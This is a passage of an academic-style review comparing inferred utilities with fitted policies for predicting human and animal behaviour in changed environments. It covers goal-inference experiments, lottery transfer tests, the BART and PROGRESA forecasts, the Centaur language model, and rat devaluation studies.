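A small example shows how the same jump can lead to different predictions. Suppose Gergely's circle can only jump or go straight. The observer assigns prior probability 0.9 to the goal of reaching the object and 0.1 to the goal of reaching it by way of a point in the air. Whatever its goal, the circle takes the better path to that goal with probability 0.9.

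If an obstacle is in the way, jumping is the better path for both goals, so the odds between the goals stay the same however many jumps the observer sees. Once the obstacle is gone, the observer expects another jump with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If nothing was in the way, the jump was a mistake under the simple goal. One such jump makes the two goals equally likely, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, so the observer expects another jump with probability 0.5. This matches the infants who looked equally at both paths. But after three unnecessary jumps, the probability of a fourth rises to 0.89, which does not match the infants, who had watched the jump repeatedly and still showed no preference. Baker and colleagues' simulation, which allowed many intermediate points, produced a strong preference for the straight path in the first group and almost none in the second.

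The observer who saw the obstacle learned nothing about which of the two goals was right, so the confident prediction of a straight path came entirely from the prior. An average over a few sensible goals predicts that the agent will adapt, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's impartial average over rewards reproduced the old behavior.

### Predicting a path from a new starting point

Baker and colleagues tested the graded part of this account on 16 adults, who watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. The instructions said that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path. In one condition it did. In the other, it always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before going to the cheese. After each of four runs, participants rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point.

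The first run was the same in both conditions, and everyone leaned toward predicting the direct path. In the second condition, participants became more confident of the detour with each run they saw. The Bayesian model reproduced this gradual shift, although the researchers had fitted two parameters to convert its predictions to the rating scale.

The 2009 paper tested the idea more thoroughly. Baker and colleagues compared four accounts of what observers attribute to an agent:

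- a single fixed goal;
- a goal that can change along the way;
- a final goal that may have a subgoal before it;
- a heading rule, by which the agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved toward.

In the first two experiments, each with 16 participants, people judged which of three marked places an agent was heading for. In the third, 23 people predicted an agent's path from a new starting point. Its 2 × 2 × 2 design varied whether the example paths were direct or indirect, whether a wall was present, and whether the possible subgoal was near the final goal or far from it. Participants saw up to four example paths in each condition, and after each one they rated two possible new paths, one direct and one through the subgoal.

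The table gives the correlation between each account's predictions and people's average ratings. The figures for the second and third experiments are cross-validated, and those for the first use the best-fitting parameters.

| Account | Judging the goal during the movement | Judging it afterward | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.83 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
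| Goal with a subgoal | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading rule | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

When people only had to name the current goal, the heading rule did almost as well as the best inverse-planning model. Scores differed much more when people had to predict a new path. The single-goal model always predicted the direct path, even after several consistent detours. The changing-goal model interpreted each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more goal changes instead of the same detour. The researchers had to extend the changing-goal model and the heading rule to predict new paths, and how they did so may partly explain why both scored low.

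People also considered why the agent took a detour. They inferred that the spot it passed through was a subgoal only if no wall explained the detour. Their confidence in the subgoal grew with the length of the detour and the number of starting points from which the agent made it. An observer who only expected the agent to keep crossing the same square would not have distinguished between detours with and without a wall.

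The correlation of 0.96 is impressive, but the test was mild because only the starting point changed, while the walls and the goal stayed in place. Baker and colleagues had argued in 2005 that learned policies do not generalize to new environments, but this experiment did not test that claim because it did not include a fitted policy among the competing accounts. Participants also did not have to decide whether the moving dot had goals, because the instructions described it as an intelligent alien.

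The changing-goal model best matched people's ratings in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in a given setting. To support this, they calculated how well each account explained the agents' movements, without using the ratings. In each experiment, the account that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings.

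### A predator in a series of new environments

In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) changed the environment much more and included models of policy learning. Participants steered a robot around a grid of hexagonal cells, collecting coins and avoiding a predatory "blob monster". The monster liked either trees, red ground or the robot. Each game had a new layout, but the monster's preference stayed the same, and participants knew it would.

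In the first experiment, 150 people predicted each of the predator's moves before seeing it and earned a bonus for correct predictions. Their accuracy was well above chance and improved from game to game. At the end of each game they rated how much the predator liked each feature, and nearly all of them rated more accurately than they would have if they had learned nothing about its preference.

Wise and colleagues then tested which model best explained the predictions. The policy-learning models tracked which of the six directions the predator tended to take. The simplest predicted that it would repeat its last move, another gave more weight to recent moves, and a third also treated neighboring directions as more likely. The goal model planned a route to the features the predator liked and used the first step of that route as its prediction. The goal model fitted people's predictions far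 better than the policy-learning models did.

In an exploratory analysis, the best model overall combined goal-based predictions with the third kind of policy learning. Its average weight on goals was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. For individual participants, the goal model alone was most often the best.

The weight of 0.87 probably overstates the case for goals, because the policy models were very simple and ignored where the predator was. A predator that goes left when the trees are on the left and right when they are on the right has no favorite direction for such a model to learn. A policy that could see the layout, such as "take the open path toward the nearest tree", would have been a much stronger competitor. However, Wise and colleagues designed the layouts so that the predator's moves were not obvious from the features around it.

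The goal model also had two advantages. Wise and colleagues gave it the predator's true preference, which participants had to infer, and it chose moves by the same planning method that controlled the predator. Any participant who became good at predicting the predator would therefore look like someone using the goal model, whatever method they actually used.

A separate analysis compared models of how participants inferred the predator's preferences. One model calculated how predators with different possible preferences would move and compared the results with the moves participants had seen. It matched participants' ratings of the predator's preferences better than several alternatives, including a standard IRL algorithm. However, its adjusted $R^2$ was only 0.09, so it explained little of the variation in the ratings. The next best model scored −0.34, worse than predicting the average rating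 every time. The standard algorithm was also at a disadvantage because it could not handle moving features, such as the robot.

The second experiment showed that people act on such predictions. Eighty participants learned that the predator liked trees, then chose between an area rich in coins and a poorer one. Most went to the rich area unless the predator's route to the trees would cross it. A planning model that simulated the predator's route explained these choices better than one that ignored the predator or one that assumed it moved at random.

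In a third experiment, with 280 people, some participants learned the predator's preference in advance and others had to work it out. The two groups spent about as much time in the rich area. Wise and colleagues suggest that this was because the second group inferred the preference quickly. A predator that moved partly at random made people more cautious.

### Copying an action or inferring its goal

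People can also learn from others by imitation, without working out what the other person wants. Imitation is much like using a fitted policy, since both repeat what the other person did. A 2002 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, which Baker and colleagues describe, shows that even infants do not always copy. An adult switched on a light box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants also used their foreheads if her hands had been free, but most used their hands if she had been holding a blanket around herself. They seem to have treated using the forehead as part of the goal only if she could have used her hands instead.

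In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) separated imitation from inference by having participants observe an agent whose tastes differed from their own. Forty-three participants watched two agents choose among three slot machines that dispensed snacks. One agent shared the participant's tastes and the other had different ones. Participants knew which snacks each agent liked but never saw what the machines dispensed. Sometimes they chose a machine for themselves, knowing they might have to eat the snack it gave them.

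Copying the second agent would have led participants to the snacks they liked least, but they chose their own best machine about as often after watching the second agent as after watching the first. Collette and colleagues compared a model that inferred the machines' contents with an imitation model that could reverse the choices of an agent with opposite tastes. The inference model fitted better for almost every participant. The models differed most clearly on the middle machine, which some people chose often and others rarely. The inference model accounted for this variation much better.

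This is called inverse reinforcement learning, though unusually, the participants already knew the agents' preferences and used them to infer facts about the environment. The machines stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not test prediction in a changed environment, but it does show that people can keep track of someone else's preferences separately from their own. Brain scans supported this, since activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex varied with how much the agent would like a machine's likely payout, even when the participant would have disliked it.

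Charpentier, Iigaya and O’Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, studied when people imitate others and when they emulate them, meaning that they infer the other person's goal and pursue it. Participants watched a partner choose among three slot machines that gave green, red or blue tokens. Only one color was valuable at any time, and it changed without warning. The partner knew which color was valuable, but the participants did not. Colors on each machine showed how likely it was to give each token.

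One machine was unavailable on every trial, and it often changed between the partner's turn and the participant's. If the partner has been choosing the left machine, which pays mostly green, and that machine is now unavailable, an imitator chooses whichever remaining machine the partner has chosen more often. An observer who has inferred that green is valuable chooses the remaining machine with the better chance of green, even if the partner has never chosen it. Each trial on which the options change is therefore a small test of the observer's strategy across environments.

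The 30 participants used both strategies, as did 30 more in a preregistered replication. The best preregistered model shifted between the strategies according to how reliable goal inference was. It correctly predicted about 76 percent of choices by people whose data had not been used to fit it, compared with 71 percent for the best model of pure imitation and 68 percent for the best model of pure emulation. A second measure of fit favored emulation over imitation, so neither was clearly the better description on its own.

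The average weight on emulation was 0.60 when the valuable color switched often and each machine clearly favored one color, and 0.47 when the color rarely switched and the machines paid out the colors more evenly. In the replication, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43. Frequent switches make the partner's past actions a poor guide, while evenly mixed machines make it harder to tell which color the partner wants.

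Those weights are well below the 0.87 that Wise and colleagues found. The two figures come from different tasks and models, and participants here were choosing for themselves, not predicting the partner. Still, the difference makes sense, because with three machines and a color that stays valuable for a while, copying the partner's last few choices often works. In Wise and colleagues' task, the predator's favorite direction in one layout is almost useless for predicting its moves in the next, while its preference for trees remains just as informative.

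## People's own choices: fitted utilities against flexible predictors in new settings

The experiments with the animated predator showed how people predict others. To test whether people's own behavior follows a stable reward, researchers have to fit a utility function to choices in one setting and check it against choices in another. The most informative tests also fit a competing model without a utility function to the same data.

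### Putting a price on new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran the test closest to the five steps described earlier. They gathered answers from 44 groups of people, or subject pools, whom earlier researchers had asked to value lotteries. A lottery might pay $10 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The participant names the certain sum that would be just as good, which economists call the certainty equivalent. The pools range from 72 to 8,906 answers, and 30 of them come from a single study of 30 countries.

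Two kinds of utility model competed. Expected utility theory averages the utilities of the two prizes, using their probabilities as weights. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to distort the probabilities. If a lottery pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, its value is

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + \big(1-w(p)\big)\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

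Here $v(z)$ is $z^{\alpha}$ for a gain and $-(-z)^{\beta}$ for a loss, and the predicted price is the certain sum with the same value as the lottery. In the terms used so far, $v$ is the reward function and the weighting $w$ is part of the planner. The observer has to estimate four numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$.

The flexible predictors were random forests and kernel regression, two standard machine-learning methods. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions about the prizes and the probability, then predicts one price for each group. Kernel regression predicts a lottery's price from the prices of similar lotteries. Neither method even assumes that people prefer more money to less.

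When the researchers tested each model on held-out answers from the pool it was fitted to, both flexible methods beat both utility models in 38 of the 44 pools, but by a small margin. Prospect theory's average error was 6 percent larger than the forest's, and expected utility's was 21 percent larger. Liang (2025), who also worked on the transfer study, writes that machine learning can now predict bargaining, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages, among other things, better than classic economic models can.

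The researchers then fitted each model to one pool, froze it and predicted the answers in another. Some pools are hard for any model to predict, because their members disagree about what the same lottery is worth. Andrews and colleagues therefore divided each error by the best that any of the models could do in the new pool:

$$\text{normalized transfer error} = \frac{e(f_A, B)}{\min_{k}\, e(f^{k}_{B}, B)}$$

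Here $f_A$ is the model fitted to the old pool $A$, and $e(f_A, B)$ is its typical error on the answers in the new pool $B$. The denominator uses $f^k_B$, the $k$-th competing model fitted to $B$ itself. A score of 1 means that the frozen model $f_A$ did as well as the best model fitted to $B$, and a score of 3 means that its error was three times as large.

They calculated this for every pair of pools. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, prospect theory's scores ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The two methods transferred equally well in favorable cases, but the forest did far worse in bad ones and was rarely much better than prospect theory. With 44 pools, such a range will include the score in a new pool at least 81 percent of the time, provided the new pool is like a random draw from the same source as the others.

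### New people and new lotteries

The study of 30 countries counts against the obvious explanation, that flexible methods learn quirks of one group of people that the next group doesn't share. People priced the same 27 lotteries in 29 of those countries and 23 of them in the other. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these pools, the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across methods.

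If the lotteries stay the same, the forest already has a price for each of them. It predicts badly only if people in the second country value them differently, and prospect theory then fails for the same reason, because its utility function was fitted to people in the first country and held fixed. If the lotteries change, the forest must also predict prices for prizes and probabilities absent from its training data.

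Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a pool in which everyone prices an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit that answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. In a second pool, people price the same lottery at $4, and both models are wrong by $1. In a third pool, the lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people price it at $11. The utility model predicts a little under $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize.

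The forest did especially badly when fitted to any of the three pools in which the prizes never varied. The researchers' best simple rule predicts that the forest's error will be about 5.5 times prospect theory's for those pools and 1.4 times for all others. A forest fitted to data in which the prizes never vary has no information about how prices depend on them, whereas a utility model assumes a form for that dependence.

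This is good evidence that utility functions help predict choices among new options. It is weaker evidence about any individual's reward, because different people faced the new lotteries and the researchers fitted one utility function to each whole pool. The choices also involved no sequence of actions, so the models did not have to replan.

### A railway that did not yet exist

Economists can sometimes check a forecast against an environment that did not exist when they fitted the model. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden forecast how many commuters would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the 131,400 who came, according to Access Magazine (2016). McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of all trips to work.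 His team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

The detailed results are less impressive. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Kenneth Train (1977) fitted a softmax model to the choices 771 workers made before BART opened. They had chosen between driving alone, sharing a car, and taking a bus that they reached on foot or by car. The model scored each option by its cost relative to the worker's wage, the time spent riding, walking and waiting, and household characteristics such as the number of cars owned. Once BART was running, Train added three BART options, in which people reached the station on foot, by bus or by car. He gave each new option the same score as the most similar bus option for anything the measurements left out, such as comfort.

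| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Shared car | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The model predicted that 12.3 percent of commuters would use BART, and 6.8 percent did. Nearly all of the excess came from people the model predicted would walk to the station. Train then recalculated the shares without the walking option and the four people who had chosen it. BART's predicted share became 6.3 percent and its actual share 6.2 percent, the same as McFadden's figures. If McFadden's figures come from this calculation, the famous successful prediction excludes the option that the model got most wrong. McFadden did concede that the team had been, to some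 extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how willing people were to walk.

Luck also partly explains such a close match. Train's percentages imply that 39 of the 631 remaining workers used BART, and in a sample of that size, chance alone could easily move the actual share by a percentage point.

Train examined three possible causes of the errors. First, the softmax formula assumes that a new option takes the same fraction of users from every old one, but two models without that assumption still overpredicted public transport use, by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original. Second, the planners' simulation that supplied the walking times to bus stops included bus lines that did not exist yet, so the walking times were probably too short. Third, a model fitted after BART opened showed that people avoided walking to its stations for reasons that time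 and cost did not capture, so the original utility lacked something that mattered only in the new environment.

The test also cannot distinguish a utility from a fitted policy. Choosing how to get to work is a single step, so a policy that uses the same formula to assign probabilities from cost and travel time makes the same forecast. The model could forecast the use of an unbuilt railway because it described each way of travelling by features that trains share with buses.

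### Paying families to send children to school

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, describe two earlier studies that compared forecasts from a utility model and a more flexible model. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted both kinds of model to workers' retirement decisions at one firm before 1982, then forecast the effect of a bonus the firm offered that year to workers over 55 who retired. The utility model's forecast was more accurate. Keane and Wolpin fitted both kinds to young men's choices of occupation between the ages of 16 and 26, then forecast their later careers. The utility model did better for white-collar jobs and the flexible model for blue-collar jobs.

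Todd and Wolpin wanted a harder test, in which the change was entirely new to the people it affected. In 1997 the Mexican government started PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The average payment was about a quarter of a family's income. To measure the program's effect, the government randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait.

The researchers fitted a model of parents' decisions to data on families in the waiting villages, and on families in the early villages before the payments began, so nobody in the data had received a payment. The model could still predict a payment's effect because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages varied. If parents are less likely to send a child to school where children earn more, the observer can calculate how strongly money affects their choice. In the model, a payment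 for attending school has the same effect as an equal cut in the wage the child could earn.

Among children aged 12 to 15 in the early villages, the model's predictions of attendance after the payments began differed from actual attendance by only 0.5 percentage points for girls and 0.8 for boys. For girls, the model predicted an effect of about 10 points, within the range of 7.9 to 10.3 from different analyses of the experiment. An attendance rule fitted before the program, with no term for the payments, would have predicted no effect, which is the failure Lucas warned of.

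The model did worse in other respects. It predicted about the same effect for boys as for girls, but the experiment found a smaller effect for boys, usually too small to distinguish from zero. Its prediction of boys' attendance with payments was still accurate because it tended to put their attendance without payments a few points too low, which offset the error. Among pupils who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, it overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Todd and Wolpin published the final version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

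In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) fitted a simpler model of boys' schooling using only data from villages still waiting for payments. The model predicted that payments would raise enrollment by 3.1 percentage points, but the experiment showed a rise of 5. They attribute the shortfall to the assumption that a payment works like a cut in wages. Adding data from villages that received payments raised the model's estimate to 4.7, but those data already included the effect it was supposed to predict.

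With the larger data set, Attanasio and colleagues could estimate the effects of payments and wages separately. A peso of payment counted for about four times as much in parents' decisions as a peso of wages. They suggest that extra income may be worth more to a family when the child is in school. The first model also left out a change that the program caused in the environment. Fewer children looked for work, so children's wages rose by about 6 percent, which made school less attractive. Allowing for this moved the first model's prediction even further below the true effect.

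Both teams' utilities predicted the direction of the change correctly. The teams used somewhat different samples, and for boys one utility overestimated the effect while the other underestimated it. A prediction of 3.1 points is closer to 5 than a prediction of zero is, so the inferred utility was useful even where one of its assumptions was wrong.

### Preferences that depend on the task

The lottery study asked participants only one kind of question, so it did not test whether a utility fitted to their prices would predict their behavior in another task. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* by having 1,507 people complete six tasks that researchers use to measure willingness to take risks.

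A person who appeared cautious in one task might appear bold in another, and even the ranking of participants by willingness to take risks changed from task to task. The parameters of prospect theory also changed, although they are supposed to describe the person and not the task. Pedroni and colleagues conclude that people may partly construct their risk preferences when someone asks about them.

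This result is worse for the cross-environment test than any error in the Mexican forecasts, because here the same people did both tasks. But it doesn't show which part of the model failed. Pedroni and colleagues also found that people used different strategies in different tasks. A person could have one stable attitude to risk but several planners, and a researcher who assumed a single planner would then infer several attitudes.

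Changing the available options can be enough to make a utility model mispredict people's choices. In *Two sides of the same coin* (2021), Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri had 800 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols gave more points. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol gave the prize 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent. The experimenters then combined the symbols into new pairs.

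One of the new pairs combines the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People tended to choose the second, which had been the better symbol in its old pair, even though the first would earn them more points on average.

The fitted policy does better here. In the first phase, people usually chose one of these symbols and avoided the other, so an observer who expects those habits to continue correctly predicts their mistaken choice, which resembles mistakes starlings make. A utility for points, combined with a planner that knows how many points each symbol yields, predicts the opposite choice.

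Bavard and colleagues explain the choice by assuming that people learn each symbol's value relative to the range of outcomes in its pair. After rescaling, 10 points in one pair and 1 point in the other both count as 1. The two symbols are then worth 0.25 and 0.75, so the person chooses the second. A model with this learning rule predicts the mistake and still assumes that people want more points. But the observer has to know which pair each symbol was in when the person learned about it, because a symbol's payoffs alone no longer determine its value.

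### Changing the cost of a step

Researchers who study movement often have a better idea in advance of what the reward is. At a given speed, people usually take about the number of steps per minute that uses the least energy. A habit learned in childhood would produce the same pattern, so researchers cannot tell from ordinary walking whether people are following such a habit or still adjusting their steps to save energy.

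Selinger and colleagues (2015), in *Humans can continuously optimize energetic cost during walking*, separated the two by changing how much energy walking took at different step rates. Volunteers wore motorized knee braces that resisted the leg more at some step rates than at others, so the rate that used the least energy became higher than usual for some walkers and lower for others. A policy fitted to normal walking predicts that people will keep their old rate, while a reward for saving energy predicts that they will shift toward the new lowest-energy rate.

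The walkers shifted toward the new optimum within minutes, even though it saved less than 5 percent of the energy. When the experimenters briefly forced them away from it, they returned within seconds. Some people did not start to adapt until they had tried a range of step rates. Until then, the old habit would have predicted their behavior better, although they saved energy once they had discovered how.

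This experiment had an advantage over the economic ones because the researchers could directly measure how much energy each step rate used and could move the optimum in both directions. But they started from a hypothesis about energy rather than inferring the reward from the walkers' behavior, so the result supports that particular reward and not a general method for finding one.

### A fitted policy with wide experience

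A random forest trained on a single pool is a weak baseline. Andrews and colleagues found that its disadvantage shrank when they trained the models on three pools instead of one. Training on much more varied data might therefore allow a fitted policy to predict behavior in new environments too.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy, called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote every experiment as text, and Centaur learned to predict the participant's next response from the instructions and everything that had happened so far. This is large-scale behavioral cloning, with a written description of the environment as an input to the policy.

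For each response, the researchers calculated the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what the person did. The table shows the averages, so lower numbers are better. Psychologists had designed each specialized model for a particular kind of task, and many of these models learn from rewards.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized model |
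|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first row is a held-out test, in which Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. The other rows concern experiments outside its training data. The most striking result is in the row with the third option, where the specialized model did only slightly better than guessing evenly among the three options, which would score 1.10. Centaur's score there means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 66 percent. Centaur also predicted people's choices in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, where smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent.

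These results show that fitted policies can predict behavior outside the environment in which they were fitted. They are weaker evidence that Centaur can predict how people adapt, because two of the changes were mild. In the second row, participants in the original task choose spaceships to reach planets with treasure. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets but keeps the same structure of choices and consequences, so only the description changed. In the third row, Centaur had not been fitted to any task with exactly three options, but it had been fitted to similar tasks with two options and with more than three.

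Another difficulty is that Centaur predicts each choice in the new task using the participant's earlier choices in that task. Its parameters stay fixed, but it does not have to predict in advance how the person will adapt. Once someone has begun to favor the third option, Centaur can use those choices to predict the next one.

### Predicting the next choice and producing a sequence

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show how much predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones differs from generating a whole sequence of choices. Suppose the left option pays off more often for 50 trials, and then the right option does. A person might choose left 50 times and then right 50 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, although it doesn't use any information about rewards. If the rule instead generated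 its own choices, starting with left, it would choose left forever, even after right became the better option.

Namazova and colleagues also had each model play the task alone, with its own earlier choices as the history. After the reversal, Centaur shifted only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never shifted. Llama without the extra training predicted the next choice less accurately but reversed more clearly. The choices the models had to predict came from a simulated learner, but people and animals are known to switch within several trials of such a reversal.

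The evidence from a second task is mixed. Participants choose between two options either once or six times, and they explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do. The two teams measured different things, and a model can earn about as much as people without reproducing the pattern the task was designed to reveal.

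They also tried a card-sorting test that was not part of Centaur's training. Participants must work out from feedback whether to sort by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialized model was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating people's choices. The specialized model had an advantage, though, because the researchers had fitted it to card-sorting data, while Centaur had to generalize from other tasks.

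A stricter test would give each model only the instructions for a new task and have it predict the whole course of people's behavior, including when they adapt. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to fit the utility model and the policy to the same earlier tasks and then freeze both. None of these comparisons with Centaur met all of those conditions. Centaur also builds on a language model from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about what a policy built on a newer model could do.

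### Does it matter that Centaur has no goals to infer?

Critics have argued that Centaur would explain little even if it predicted well. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behavior without cognition. It specifies no mechanism, and the same method could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a person produced them. A similar complaint about reward functions, that one can be found to fit any policy, started the argument for cross-environment tests.

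*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur works across many kinds of task. A person moves from gambling to sorting cards, but Centaur always continues a text. That is true, but it does not make Centaur's predictions less useful. The test requires a change in the environment where the person acts, and an observer may describe that environment in any way that helps.

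Another dispute concerns planning. In the spaceship task, each ship usually flies to one planet and occasionally to the other. Suppose a ship makes an unusual trip and the passenger finds treasure. Someone who repeats successful actions will choose the same ship again. Someone who plans will choose the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people repeat, some plan, and many do a mixture. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play alone, it produced the same range of behavior.

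*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the two distributions match, but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by looking ahead. A network may have learned to look ahead without a built-in mechanism, but its choices alone cannot show whether it has. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gives a reason for caution, finding that details of how a task is carried out reliably distinguish people from current AI agents, even when both perform equally well.

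Rawat and Rust note that economists need to know people's preferences to calculate whether a policy makes them better off. A model like Centaur might one day predict exactly how many Mexican children a payment would bring into school, but without an inferred utility the government would still not know how much the payment was worth to their families. The calculation is only as good as the inferred utility, however, and the two studies of PROGRESA disagree about whether a peso is worth more to a family when its child is in school.

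## Animal experiments that change the outcome, the route or the options

Almost twenty years before Ng and Russell's paper, psychologists were changing rats' environments to find out why rats press levers. An experimenter can't tell a rat that something has changed, so the rat has to discover it. This makes it harder to be sure what the rat knows, but gives the experimenter control over everything the rat has experienced.

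Most of these experimenters assumed an obvious reward, such as food or safety, rather than inferring one with an algorithm. They compared what an animal would do if it planned for that reward with what it would do if it repeated its old behavior. Their results, like those of the walking experiment with knee braces, are evidence about particular rewards, not about methods for inferring rewards.

### Making the food unpleasant

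Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food. A fitted policy predicts that both groups will press the lever as before, because the box, the lever and their hunger are the same. A reward for food, combined with planning, predicts that rats will press less if the food they worked for made them ill. Those rats did press less than the rats made ill by the free food, which had been just as sick but had no reason to avoid the lever.

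In such tests, pressing the lever produces no food. If it did, a rat with a fixed policy could taste the unpleasant food, gradually learn to press less, and look like a rat that had planned.

Changing an outcome's value normally makes a frozen reward out of date. The experimenter can measure the new value separately by offering the food away from the lever and seeing how much the rat eats. The observer can then lower the food's score without refitting anything to the lever presses. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes an experiment of this kind with two foods. On one day the rats ate one food for 15 minutes and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On another day they ate the other food and received harmless salt water. After five cycles, each rat had one food that had been paired with nausea and one that had not,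 so the experimenters could compare how hard the same rat worked for each.

Feeding a rat until it is full also lowers the value of food, but the rat may not know this in advance. Rats learn what a food is worth largely by eating it, which psychologists call incentive learning. A rat that has only eaten the pellets while hungry may keep pressing the lever when full, because it hasn't learned how little it enjoys them in that state. An observer who lowered the food's score as soon as the rat was full would then mispredict its behavior, even if the rat was planning.

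### Habits, and the difficulty of producing them

Training the rats for longer can reverse the result. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), moderately trained rats press less for a spoiled food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing for it. Psychologists define a habit by this failure to adjust. The same inferred reward therefore predicts a rat's behavior after moderate training but mispredicts it after extensive training, when a fitted policy does better. Before the food is spoiled, an observer may see no difference between the two groups.

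*Stimulus control of habits* shows that a habit can completely hide a change in value. Rats learned to press one of two levers depending on a signal. Some then became ill after eating the sugar pellets they had worked for, and soon ate far fewer. When these rats returned to the levers and no pellets came, they pressed as much as healthy rats and still chose the correct lever for each signal. They pressed less than healthy rats only in a later test, when pressing produced pellets again. An observer who saw only the test without pellets would have concluded that the rats still liked the pellets.

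But long training does not always produce habits. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* compared rats that had practiced a sequence of actions for 20 days with rats that had practiced for 60. On an overall measure, both groups adjusted equally well when the food lost its value. An action can apparently become automatic and still be sensitive to its consequences.

The effect has been even harder to find in people. De Wit and colleagues looked for it in five experiments. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant electric shock to the left or right wrist. One group practiced twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the students so. A student acting from habit would keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. More practice should have made this more common, but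 it did not in this experiment or the other four.

Two of those experiments repeated the only earlier study in which long training had made people's behavior more habitual. In that study of 31 people, those who had pressed keys for snacks on three days were less likely than those trained on one day to stop working for a snack they had eaten their fill of. De Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect an effect of that size, and they tested at least 24 in each group. Four laboratories later made a joint, preregistered attempt to induce habits and found no statistical evidence that the amount of training had an overall effect.

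These failures don't show that people have no habits. Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with years of driving home by the same road, and announcing that one wrist is safe may prompt people to think before they act. But the failures do make it harder to explain why a person doesn't adjust, since the cause could be a strong habit or weak planning. People with compulsive disorders often do poorly on such tests, and de Wit and colleagues suspect that weak planning is the better explanation for them.

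### Taking away an obstacle

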